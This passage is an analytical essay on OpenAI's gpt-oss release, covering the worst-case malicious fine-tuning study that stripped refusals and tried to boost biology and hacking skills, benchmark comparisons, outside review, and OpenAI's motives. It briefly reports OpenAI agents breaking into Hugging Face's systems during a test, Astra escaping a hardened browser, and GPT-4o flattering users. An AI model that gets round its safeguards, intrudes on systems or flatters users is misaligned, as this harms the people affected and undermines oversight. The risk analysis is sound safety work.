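That last assumption depends more on expertise than on money. OpenAI reports in the model card that training gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an illustrative $2 an hour, that would cost $4.2 million, also a seven-figure sum. Building such a model costs far more than its final training run, because the developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments. Still, the attacker in the study resembles a company or a small state program much more than a lone fraudster.

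The High threshold in biology is about novices, but with open weights only one skilled person has to do the retraining. If that person publishes the retrained model, any novice can download it.

The study left out both attackers and well-meaning people with more money than this. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, reviewed OpenAI's method and gave the example of a well-meaning biology start-up that retrains the model heavily for its own work and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

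### Two kinds of malicious fine-tuning

The simpler kind only removes refusals. Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The grader rewarded compliance with unsafe requests. With little adjustment, this training cut the refusal rate to nearly 0%, and the model did as well as before on general science questions. OpenAI therefore knew before the launch that a competent attacker could undo its refusal training.

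The more demanding kind of training aims to make the model better at something dangerous. An attacker might do this deliberately, but well-intentioned training can have the same effect. For example, making a model better at finding security flaws helps both defenders and criminals. The researchers used the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, a system most attackers could not match.

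OpenAI had already put gpt-oss through extensive reinforcement learning on a broad range of tasks, so it did not expect dramatic gains and looked for targeted improvements in narrow areas.

### Biology

For the biology model, the researchers removed refusals and also trained the model to search the web while reasoning, because earlier OpenAI work had found that browsing raises scores on biological risk tests. They also trained it to answer specialist biology questions and to find errors that o3 had inserted into laboratory procedures. gpt-oss was furthest behind human experts at finding such errors.

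OpenAI then ran four main tests and compared the fine-tuned model with o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Test | Skill | Human baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating biological threats | About 20% | Worse | Within noise of all three |
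| Tacit Knowledge | Know-how that is hard to find in print | 80% | One point better | Comparable to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Fixing errors in published lab procedures | 54% | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| TroubleshootingBench | Fixing errors in unpublished lab procedures | 36.4% | Worse | Significantly better |

Most of the gain from fine-tuning came from the model no longer refusing requests and being able to browse. It did very well on written biology questions but still scored below the expert baselines on both tests of fixing lab procedures. On the Tacit Knowledge test, the study put gpt-oss one point ahead of o3, while OpenAI's model card puts o3 ahead. The one-point lead means little, because the study used a near-final version of gpt-oss and the lead disappears in the final version.

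Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing what open-weight models could do. On most of the tests, at least one existing open-weight model already matched or nearly matched the released version of gpt-oss.

TroubleshootingBench is the exception, and it may be the most realistic of the four. Scientists with PhDs wrote down procedures they had used in the lab that weren't available online, so a model can't have memorized the answers. They then described what would happen if someone got a step wrong. Both the released gpt-oss and the fine-tuned version did significantly better than the rival models, but all the models' scores were fairly low, below the 36.4% that only the top fifth of 12 human experts reached.

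SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks from new technology, ran four further tests with OpenAI, covering knowledge of dangerous pathogens, molecular biology methods, virology troubleshooting and expertise that only a few specialists have. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. SecureBio also tried longer design tasks and probed the model by hand. Overall, OpenAI reported, SecureBio found the model generally better than DeepSeek's and less reliable than o3.

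Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 were released while OpenAI was still testing, too late for SecureBio to include them in its comparison. OpenAI ran its own follow-up tests and found both competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss. If OpenAI had finished a few weeks sooner, its model would have been somewhat ahead of the best open-weight baseline. By August it was roughly level with the two new models, though it was no less dangerous in itself. Marginal risk is supposed to depend on which other models are available, but this also means that releases by two Chinese companies helped make OpenAI's look acceptable.

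### Halving the biology data

OpenAI had also tried to limit what gpt-oss learned. It filtered hazardous material out of the training data, especially on biological weapons, and cut several biology datasets to about half their usual weight. To see whether the cut had worked, the researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model that was about equally good at general science and mathematics and had not had its biology data reduced. After they removed both models' refusals, the two performed about equally well on biology too, so halving the datasets' weight had no substantial effect.

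OpenAI published this result even though its own safeguard had performed disappointingly. It also found the result somewhat reassuring, because if removing half the biology data barely weakened the model, an attacker who put the data back might gain little.

The comparison doesn't show that filtering is useless, because it tested a reduction in general biology data rather than the removal of the most hazardous documents, and the two models also differed in other ways. Wallace and colleagues said that further training on the documents that had been filtered out might make the model more dangerous than their method had. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions filtering on other grounds, arguing that it may do little to stop an attacker from retraining a model.

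### Cybersecurity

The hacking tests used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program to find hidden text. The researchers trained gpt-oss on 264 of them, mostly at high school and college level, and kept the professional ones for the final test. The model worked in a Linux environment with standard security tools and could browse the web, except for sites that held solutions.

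The training had little effect. Scores on the professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. However, in the model card, OpenAI put the fine-tuned version only 3 percentage points behind o3 on those challenges.

The method helped in biology but failed in hacking for several reasons. The original gpt-oss never refused in the hacking tests, so removing refusals changed nothing. Browsing didn't help either, because the model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases and found something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches too early. Three other techniques, including training on successful solutions from a precursor to o3, added no more than four points each.

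OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated computer networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, where an attacker has to chain several steps together to reach a goal. A security professional could probably get through all five, but every model, including o3, scored 0% without hints. The two documents differ on whether any model succeeded with hints. The 0% score is the most reassuring result in the study, because the networks were simpler than a real company's, and a model that can't break into them is unlikely to carry out a major attack on its own.

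A real attacker can simply keep trying, however. The professional challenges were scored on whether at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, and Wallace and colleagues extended the curve to larger numbers with the formula

share solved after *k* attempts = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

where *p* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and *α* allows for the fact that a model tends to fail in the same way again. If *p* were 10% and every attempt were independent (*α* = 1), 14 attempts would be enough to solve 75% of the challenges. If *α* were 0.5, it would take 174. Fitting the formula to the actual scores, the researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts to reach 75%.

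They thought that needing so many attempts would deter attackers who had to stay unnoticed on a live system, but might be feasible for well-resourced attackers privately searching published source code for flaws. Attackers searching privately probably wouldn't need to be well-resourced. A page on Princeton's HAL leaderboard, *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)*, lists a price of $0.15 per million tokens (word fragments) that the model reads and $0.60 per million that it writes. If each attempt involved reading a million tokens and writing 100,000, 367 attempts would cost about $77. However, the figure of 367 is only an extrapolation, and solving practice challenges is easier than finding unknown flaws in real software, of which the training set had no examples.

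### From "below o3" to "safe enough"

OpenAI's case for release depends on three claims: the fine-tuned gpt-oss is at most about as capable as o3, o3 is below High, and a model below High is safe enough to publish. The tests support the first claim fairly well, at least for the methods OpenAI tried, but the other two are less certain.

In biology, o3 was not far below the threshold. METR pointed out that it had beaten the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA, so its classification depended heavily on that one test. o3 later fell short of the experts on TroubleshootingBench as well, which makes the classification somewhat more secure. But on July 17, less than three weeks before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI had treated its new ChatGPT Agent as High in biology. *Risky Business*, an assessment by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats,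 praised OpenAI for doing so "even without definitive evidence of risk". The two decisions are compatible, since ChatGPT Agent was a different product with more abilities than o3. Still, OpenAI was cautious about a system whose access it could cut off, whereas an error about gpt-oss would be permanent. That difference gives a developer reason to want a wider safety margin for open weights than for a closed model, but OpenAI described no such margin.

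The human baselines are also ambiguous. On Tacit Knowledge, every model in OpenAI's comparison scored above 63%, the threshold for the top fifth of experts, but none scored above 80%, the consensus score obtained by combining the experts' most common answers, so whether a model passed depends on which baseline is used. For ProtocolQA, Wallace and colleagues described 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card lists it as the experts' consensus score and gives 42% for the median expert. All the models scored below both figures, so the discrepancy doesn't matter here, but it would for a slightly better model.

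A deeper problem is that OpenAI defines High by how much a model helps novices, but compares models with people who have PhDs. A model could fall short of every expert baseline and still help a novice complete a step they couldn't manage alone. The tests could also overstate the risk, because a model might answer written questions well and someone following its advice might still fail in the laboratory. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for the steps OpenAI considers hardest, and none compared how novices did with and without the model.

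The study may also have underestimated what an attacker could get out of gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and others had improved results by splitting a task among several cooperating AI agents. They did try having the model answer a biology question many times and choosing its most common answer, but this didn't help. The weights will also be around for years, so attackers will be able to use methods that nobody had in August 2025.

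The comparison with other open-weight models was also unfair, because OpenAI didn't fine-tune DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 or Qwen3 in the same way. Correcting this would mostly strengthen OpenAI's case. Fine-tuning would have made the rivals more dangerous, so gpt-oss would have added less to the existing danger than the study suggests. A bigger weakness is that the researchers compared only test scores, though they acknowledged that models also differ in how easy they are to run and retrain. The larger gpt-oss model runs on a single processor, for which Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 are far too big, so an attacker with one machine might gain more from gpt-oss than its scores imply.

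OpenAI did not fine-tune gpt-oss specifically for AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold in this category if its effect is roughly equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The company tested the released model and the version without refusals on software and research tasks, and judged that both fell clearly short of the threshold. It argued that fine-tuning would add little because gpt-oss had already trained on many such tasks. The failure of the cyber training makes this plausible, but OpenAI could have tested it and did not.

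OpenAI may still have been right to think gpt-oss safe enough. There is good evidence that the model could not carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, and decent evidence that it added little to the biological danger from models already available. The evidence is weaker on whether a novice with gpt-oss would be more dangerous than a novice without any such model. Wallace and colleagues were fairly candid about these limits, calling their results noisy and leaving the final judgment of risk to a broader process. They also warned that small steps from one open-weight release to the next could add up to High or even Critical capability.

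### What the outside reviewers could see

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to criticize the method before the launch. METR later published its own account of the process, which a nondisclosure agreement required it to submit to OpenAI for approval. METR said this did not alter its conclusions, but at OpenAI's request it removed one passage describing differences between the published study and an earlier draft.

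OpenAI kept the review narrow, asking for suggestions that were relevant to catastrophic risk, would improve the tests or the fine-tuning, and were feasible within 14 business days. The early draft that the reviewers received contained results for o4-mini, the model OpenAI had used to try out the method. METR did not assess gpt-oss's overall capabilities or say whether OpenAI should publish the weights, so its review was not an approval of the release.

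Within these limits the review seems to have improved the study. METR made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. Following them, OpenAI:

- reran every model on a corrected ProtocolQA, after an earlier version had overestimated performance;
- trained gpt-oss on procedures with deliberate errors;
- showed how scores changed with more attempts;
- stated its assumptions about the attacker;
- reported results for a version with only the refusals removed, so that readers could distinguish an unwilling model from an incapable one.

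METR counted these five urgent recommendations as implemented. The sixth was to provide clear criteria for classifying a model as High, and METR considered it only partly addressed. OpenAI explained why it used ProtocolQA, but otherwise said it decides through a "holistic process" that considers test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the point again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning cutoffs set in advance. It did not tell METR what the thresholds were, how it chose them or how the registration worked.

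According to METR, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted. METR's own table adds up to eight: five of seven on drawing out the model's abilities, two of six on additional tests, one of three requests for information, and zero of one on safeguards. The disputed item may be the one about High criteria, which METR didn't count as implemented. In the model card, OpenAI gave totals only for all the reviewers together: it acted on 11 of 22 recommendations, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. These figures also conflict with METR's, because subtracting METR's share would leave the other reviewers with six urgent recommendations out of only five in total. The two organizations evidently counted differently. The most significant of the three urgent requests that OpenAI said it turned down was to use a stronger setup on every test, taking the best of several answers. OpenAI expected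 limited gains from this.

Outsiders can't tell what test score would have led OpenAI to keep the gpt-oss weights private, or whether its leaders would have accepted such a result. This matters for safety. It also limits what the study shows about OpenAI's beliefs, because running a test is good evidence of worry only if a bad result would have stopped the launch. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* originally stated in its abstract that the findings "contributed to our decision to release the model", which suggests that they had some influence. The later conference version no longer mentions the decision and concludes that the additional harm from the release is limited.

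The study is still some evidence that people with influence over the release took misuse seriously. A company that cared only about appearances could have reported refusal rates, as others did, and few customers would have complained. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer whose leaders believe in the danger would run such a test before publishing with probability 0.8, and one whose leaders don't would do so with probability 0.4, because of its reputation or fear of lawsuits. Observing the test then halves the odds that the leaders don't believe in the danger. In the earlier example, publishing a weak model multiplied those odds by 1.5, so the test more than offsets it. Starting from even odds, the release and the test together would leave a 43% probability that the leaders don't believe in the danger. But this applies only to misuse. The study is almost no evidence about whether OpenAI's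 leaders fear that AI will escape human control, since nobody expected gpt-oss to be capable of that.

### Tests after the release

The most useful independent figures come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which compared American and Chinese models, including gpt-oss. Kimi K2 Thinking, a successor to the Kimi model in OpenAI's study, came out in November 2025.

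| Test (percentage solved) | gpt-oss | DeepSeek R1-0528 | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 42.2 | 36.0 | 50.5 | 65.6 |
| Cybench (hacking) | 49.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 73.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 42.6 | 44.6 | 56.2 | 63.0 |
| GPQA (science questions) | 71.2 | 81.3 | 83.8 | 86.9 |

OpenAI's claim that gpt-oss did not significantly advance open-weight models was about biology, and in cybersecurity it had compared the model only with o3. CAISI compared gpt-oss with other open-weight models on hacking, and it beat DeepSeek R1-0528 by 6 points on one benchmark and 14 on the other. On Cybench it also scored higher than Kimi K2 Thinking, which came out three months later, and slightly higher than Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4. CAISI left out the original Kimi K2 and the Qwen3 model that OpenAI had used, so its results don't prove that gpt-oss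 was the best open-weight model for hacking when it came out. They do suggest that the release advanced open-weight models more in cybersecurity than in biology. OpenAI's argument on hacking therefore has to rest on low absolute risk, which the model's failures on the simulated networks support.

On science questions, gpt-oss did much worse than its rivals. This is consistent with OpenAI's claim that it added little in biology, although performance on general science is only a rough indicator of dangerous skills.

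CAISI's scores were also lower than OpenAI's own. In the model card, gpt-oss scored 62.4% on SWE-Bench Verified, almost 20 points above CAISI's figure, and 80.1% on GPQA, about 9 points above. Much of this difference may come from how testers prompt the model, which tools they provide and how much computing they allow. Because these choices can change a score by this much, a 3-point gap between gpt-oss and o3 provides little safety margin, even when one laboratory tests both models.

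In an earlier CAISI evaluation, from September 2025, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when given a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards. The American reference models answered 8%. CAISI evaluated four American models, including gpt-oss. If gpt-oss's rate is near 8%, OpenAI's refusal training was a real obstacle for casual users who download the model and don't modify it. The training offers no protection against someone who retrains the model, as OpenAI had shown before the launch.

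The Princeton leaderboard gives some independent support on self-improvement. On CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers, *GPT-OSS-120B (August 2025)* scored about 9% and 11% in two setups. A system that fails about nine in ten of these tasks is far from being able to replace a research engineer, although better tools might raise its score.

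None of these outside tests repeated the malicious fine-tuning, so the central finding still depends on OpenAI's account. There is also no accepted method for repeating the fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that researchers use different attacks, assumptions about attackers and measures of success. It tries to supply a common method by running nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models.

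Wallace and colleagues did not expect their reassuring result to last. If progress continued at a similar pace, they wrote, even small open-weight models might reach High, and developers would need new ways to publish safely. By April 2026 the best closed models were far more capable than o3, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored higher than every human expert on the knowledge tests run by SecureBio. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the open-weight model's hacking ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released only four months before GLM-5.2.

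## Why OpenAI published gpt-oss and kept stronger models closed

OpenAI could publish gpt-oss because the model had passed the company's own tests, but that doesn't explain why the company wanted to publish it. OpenAI had kept its main language models closed since GPT-2, and its business was selling access to them. Altman had also warned for years about where AI was heading.

### What Altman warned of, and when

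Altman's worry about AI and his wish to build it first both predate OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an email he sent on May 25, 2015, to Elon Musk, with whom he co-founded the lab later that year. Altman wrote that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, it seemed good for someone other than Google to do it first. In 2016 Ilya Sutskever wrote that as OpenAI got closer to building AI, "it will make sense to start being less open". Musk agreed, according to emails reported by Fortune (2024). So OpenAI's founders planned to become less open years before they had a product to protect, though they may also have had business reasons if they expected to build something very valuable.

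In 2023, the year he signed the extinction statement, Altman told a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco that GPT-4 was not an existential risk, but asked, "how sure are we that GPT-9 won't be?", according to Fast Company Middle East. The Decoder reported that in Munich the same year, he predicted that good open models would lag behind commercial ones, giving developers time to learn how to make them safe. He expected this lag to matter more as AI became more powerful.

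Sam Altman's warnings grew more frequent in 2026. On June 17 he told leaders at the G7 summit in France, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine" (The Star, *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants*, 2026). By early July he had proposed international governance of AI, modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, during an internal test. In a September 2 interview (Allen, *Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026), Altman described AI companies as "sailing in unknown waters" and said he expected progress on safety to set the pace of releases from then on. But he also said he didn't want to sound "too doomer" and that things had gone quite well so far.

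Three weeks later, on September 23, Altman told the UN Security Council that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%. He argued that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control. He said the two main dangers were that humanity could lose control of its future to AI and that AI could give a small group too much power (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). He also asked for standards that would support both open and closed developers.

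Taken literally, a ban on any catastrophic risk would rule out gpt-oss and every other capable model, since nobody can show that the risk is zero. Altman had used a much looser standard when he launched gpt-oss, writing that "far more good than bad will come from it", which implies some bad. But the speech was mostly about keeping future models under control, and gpt-oss was far too weak to raise that concern. His request on behalf of open developers suggests he saw no conflict between publishing some weights and fearing a catastrophe.

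### The 2022 plan for an open model

The frankest explanation of why OpenAI might publish weights is in an email Altman sent its board on October 1, 2022, almost three years before gpt-oss was released. He proposed a language model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own hardware, and he wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". The email became public in 2026 through Musk v. Altman, Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's turn from a nonprofit into a business, and Willison (2026) quoted the passage.

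Altman told the board that such a release would discourage other developers from publishing comparable models and make it harder for new projects to raise money. A start-up that hoped to make its name with an open model of GPT-3's quality would have little new to offer once OpenAI had given one away, and investors would hesitate to pay for training a model like one they could download for free. OpenAI would lose only some sales of a two-year-old model. *Highlights musk v altman openai* describes further evidence from the lawsuit that OpenAI's leaders were quite concerned about Stability, including a message in which Sutskever worried that they were treating open source as "a side show".

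Altman's private email to the board is better evidence of his motive than a launch announcement, because he wasn't trying to impress the public, though he did have to persuade the directors. The email is much weaker evidence about whether he believed in the danger. Someone who expected a race between AI companies to end badly would also want fewer companies in it, and a model like GPT-3 was too weak to cause a catastrophe.

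The email counts against one of the more flattering explanations, that OpenAI publishes weights because it fears a monopoly. A leader with that fear would be unlikely to try to deny new competitors funding, or to keep the strongest models closed, as OpenAI has. Altman may still sincerely dislike the idea of a few companies running the world, but in 2026 he proposed government standards as the remedy.

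OpenAI did not carry out the 2022 plan. Other labs had released open models better than GPT-3 long before OpenAI published gpt-oss, so a free model from OpenAI could no longer keep them out of the market. At most, it could win back some of the developers using their models.

### DeepSeek, customers and "democratic AI"

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, an open-weight reasoning model that performed well at much lower cost than its American rivals. Soon afterward, Altman posted his "wrong side of history" reply on Reddit. In the reply, which Willison preserved, Altman admitted that some colleagues disagreed with him and wrote that a new open source strategy was "not our current highest priority". On March 31 he announced that OpenAI would publish a model.

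DeepSeek probably made an open-weight release a higher priority for OpenAI, but there was also a more commercial reason. OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that startups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for specialized tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data. OpenAI couldn't offer them that with closed models.

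People in the industry said much the same in Goldman (2025), *Why OpenAI caved to open-source*. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the data company Databricks, thought OpenAI would lose influence and goodwill among developers if it ignored open models. Rowan Curran, an analyst at Forrester, pointed out that some customers need part of a system to run on their own machines, and that with an open model OpenAI would not have to use another developer's model for that part. Rao also predicted that the model would be big but not too big, because OpenAI could not release one that competed with its paid products.

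On the day of the announcement, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that the United States needed a balance of open and closed models for American-led democratic AI to prevail over Chinese authoritarian AI. He argued that open models spread democratic principles, while closed ones protect the country's strategic advantage and prevent misuse. Rao responded that OpenAI was "talking out of both sides" by calling open models dangerous while wanting the following they attract. Goldman recalled that OpenAI had previously justified staying closed partly by saying that Chinese firms would use its technology to improve their own models.

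OpenAI's launch post, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), repeated the political case, arguing that broad access to capable open models made in the United States "helps expand democratic AI rails". The argument has some merit, because businesses will build on open models whether or not OpenAI supplies one, and an American supplier may gain influence over the tools and standards they use. But it is weak as an argument about values, because anyone can download gpt-oss, including the authoritarian governments Lehane had in mind, and the same fine-tuning that removes refusals can remove any other behavior OpenAI considers democratic.

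OpenAI also argued that the release would help safety research. It had not trained gpt-oss to make its written reasoning look acceptable, and it hoped outsiders would use that reasoning to study how to catch a misbehaving model. It offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems. The prizes are some evidence that OpenAI's leaders cared about safety, although the sum is small for a company that had just raised $40 billion.

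OpenAI first planned to release the model before the end of June 2025. The Decoder's *OpenAI postpones open-weight AI until summer* reported that Altman attributed the first delay to "unexpected and quite amazing" research progress. In July he postponed the release indefinitely for the extra safety tests. Phillips, in *OpenAI delays its first open-source AI model in years challenging DeepSeek*, presented the second delay as a sign that OpenAI was struggling to keep up with Chinese open-weight developers. The July delay is slight evidence that OpenAI's safety concern was sincere, but the first delay showed that the company would also postpone the model to improve it.

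### Where OpenAI drew the line

OpenAI rated gpt-oss below High in all three categories of its Preparedness Framework. It treated ChatGPT Agent as High in biology and kept it closed. In February 2026 it released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, which was also closed. OpenAI describes a model that is High in cybersecurity as one that can either develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws or meaningfully assist complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

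The first model to reach the Critical threshold was GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, 2026, in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could no longer rule out a Critical rating, and on September 1 it confirmed one in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it meets either of these conditions:

- without human intervention, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected, real-world critical systems;
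- given only a broad goal, it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish.

In expert-led tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. It also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user account full control.

Despite the Critical rating, OpenAI began offering Astra to business customers in its trusted access program on September 3, with wider access planned over the following days, according to Wu (2026), in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI can therefore sell a model rated Critical, but it must have strong enough safeguards first, and nearly all of the safeguards it described depend on keeping the weights private.

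In one set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of disallowed requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because a determined attacker will sometimes get past refusals, OpenAI also runs separate programs that look for abuse, applies stricter limits to suspicious accounts, monitors the model's reasoning and stops tasks that appear unauthorized. It initially gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced hacking abilities. Someone who had the weights could get around all of these safeguards. OpenAI could therefore allow a closed release but rule out an open one at the same risk rating, which is a coherent reason to publish gpt-oss and keep Astra closed.

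But OpenAI never fully committed to this rule for gpt-oss. In the launch post, it wrote only that the findings from malicious fine-tuning "informed our decision". METR would have liked OpenAI to publish its thresholds, or at least share them with outside reviewers, before the tests.

### Since gpt-oss

On October 29, 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, in the same two sizes as gpt-oss. These models are versions of gpt-oss fine-tuned to sort messages and other content according to a policy written by the developer using them, so a website could use them to enforce its own rules. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) calls the release a research preview. It gave safety teams a useful tool but not a stronger general model.

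OpenAI's page for open-weight models, *Open models by OpenAI*, lists only gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard. From late September to early November, OpenAI announced GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra and a new image generator, all of them closed. Users have asked for a successor to gpt-oss on the company's forum, in *Requests to open source additional OpenAI models*. OpenAI does not appear to have explained why it hasn't released one.

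OpenAI still used gpt-oss-120b in August 2026, when it demonstrated the speed of its new chip with the model in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference*. But the gap between its open and closed models has grown much wider. At its release, gpt-oss-120b nearly matched o4-mini, a closed model then less than four months old, on core reasoning tests, according to OpenAI's figures. Fifteen months later, in early November 2026, gpt-oss-120b was apparently still the company's best open general model, while its closed models had advanced from o3 to Astra.

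This is roughly what Altman had predicted in Munich, and Wallace and colleagues had warned that even small open-weight models might soon reach High. If a new open model could learn enough from OpenAI's recent systems to become dangerous at hacking, caution would explain the wait, but not why OpenAI hasn't released a modest improvement that stays safely below High. The company may have decided that it had already achieved what it wanted with gpt-oss among developers, or that another open model wasn't worth the staff time.

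### Critics and defenders

The most developed criticism of the release was about distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, rather than weapons. In *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the release a "huge mistake" for this reason. gpt-oss shows its raw reasoning and anyone can run it cheaply, so Chinese companies could use it to produce training data and work out some of OpenAI's methods. He expected the gap between Chinese and American models to narrow, and thought people would then cite this as proof that export controls had failed. He thought OpenAI had given in to pressure from people who wanted America to lead in open models.

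It's hard to tell whether he was right. Chinese open-weight models improved quickly afterward, but they had been improving quickly before, and two of them roughly matched gpt-oss in biology before it came out. OpenAI also seems to have limited what others could learn from the model. Goldman reported an observation by Dylan Patel, the founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, that OpenAI had used only publicly known building blocks in the architecture. The model's reasoning would still be useful as training data.

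Mowshowitz was less critical of the misuse testing. He thought OpenAI was right to limit both the model's absolute danger and how far it advanced open models, provided that worse results would have stopped the release. But he thought the improvement on one biology test might be substantial, and he worried that each developer could repeat the process with a slightly better model.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tentatively supported the release, although his *Thoughts on CBRN/bio results* estimated that it would cause perhaps 2,000 additional deaths from bioterrorism. This is an average over possible futures, most of which contain no attack. For illustration, a one-in-10,000 chance of causing an attack that killed 20 million people would give the same figure. He still thought the release would prevent more deaths than it caused over the longer term, and he expected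 it to help safety researchers, including those at Redwood. The expected deaths made him reluctant to endorse it strongly.

Greenblatt also gave a 25% chance that gpt-oss would, in retrospect, look like a High model in biology, and a 35% chance for o3, which OpenAI had used for comparison. He accepted that gpt-oss was not much more dangerous than other open-weight models, but he thought the absolute level of risk mattered more for avoiding a race to the bottom among developers. He also thought OpenAI's tests did not rule out a High rating. One commenter replied that gpt-oss did well on benchmarks but badly on most other things, and so posed almost no risk. Greenblatt conceded that it might be much less capable than it looked.

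He accepted a risk that many people would find shocking and still favored publishing. OpenAI's leaders could have reasoned the same way, so their decision alone doesn't show that they thought gpt-oss, let alone AI in general, was harmless.

Other safety researchers gave OpenAI partial credit. David Manheim, who dislikes open releases of frontier models, thought the company had acted "as responsibly as possible; a very low bar", since gpt-oss was unlikely to help a bioterrorist more than models people could already use without supervision. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, praised the fine-tuning and the use of outside reviewers. But he added that OpenAI had promised testing this rigorous for all its frontier models, had not done it, and had then quietly dropped the promise. If he is right, OpenAI tested gpt-oss more carefully than some stronger closed models because it planned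 to publish the weights. That makes some sense, since it could still correct a mistake about a closed model.

### A safety threshold or a sales strategy

OpenAI may publish only models below a danger threshold it believes in, or it may give away models when doing so loses it little money and keep the ones that sell. Both explanations plausibly fit this record, because the most dangerous models are usually also the most valuable. Astra costs $10 per million tokens that it reads and $50 per million that it writes, while one Princeton leaderboard lists gpt-oss at $0.15 and $0.60. A company with no concern about bioweapons would still keep Astra closed for the revenue.

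These cases provide little evidence of whether a company is following its threshold or cares only about sales, as some illustrative probabilities show. Suppose a company following its threshold would publish a model like gpt-oss with probability 0.8 and keep one like Astra closed with probability 0.99. Suppose the probabilities for a company that cares only about sales are 0.8 and 0.95. Multiplying each pair gives the probability of both decisions, which is 0.79 for the first company and 0.76 for the second, a ratio of 1.04. An observer who initially thought the two explanations equally likely would then give the threshold explanation a probability of 51%.

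Models on which safety and sales pull in different directions would be more informative.

| Model | OpenAI's rating | What publishing would cost OpenAI | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | Below High | Little | Published |
| o3, when new | Below High | Many sales | Kept closed |
| GPT-4o, after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT | Below High | Few sales, perhaps some trade secrets | Kept closed |
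| ChatGPT Agent | High in biology | Many sales | Kept closed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity | A great many sales | Kept closed |

The threshold can't explain why OpenAI kept o3 closed, because o3 was below it. Lost sales are a less convincing explanation for GPT-4o, which is much weaker than the company's current models. OpenAI withdrew it in February 2026, and users on the forum have been asking for its weights since then. OpenAI most likely keeps it closed because it built GPT-4o as a product, with methods it doesn't want to reveal, whereas it built gpt-oss to give away. Aleksa Gordic, formerly of Google DeepMind, told Goldman that developers of open-weight models try to minimize leaks of intellectual property and remove any risk to their core business while still sharing something useful. GPT-4o's history of flattering users and encouraging self-harm may be another reason.

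Some users suspected that OpenAI had weakened gpt-oss on purpose. The model is good at science, mathematics and code but has remarkably large gaps in its knowledge of most other subjects. One commenter quoted by Mowshowitz thought OpenAI had removed general knowledge to protect ChatGPT. Others thought it had trained the model mostly on synthetic text to avoid copyright problems and harmful material. Either would produce the same gaps, but in the launch post OpenAI does direct anyone who wants images, audio or built-in tools to its paid service.

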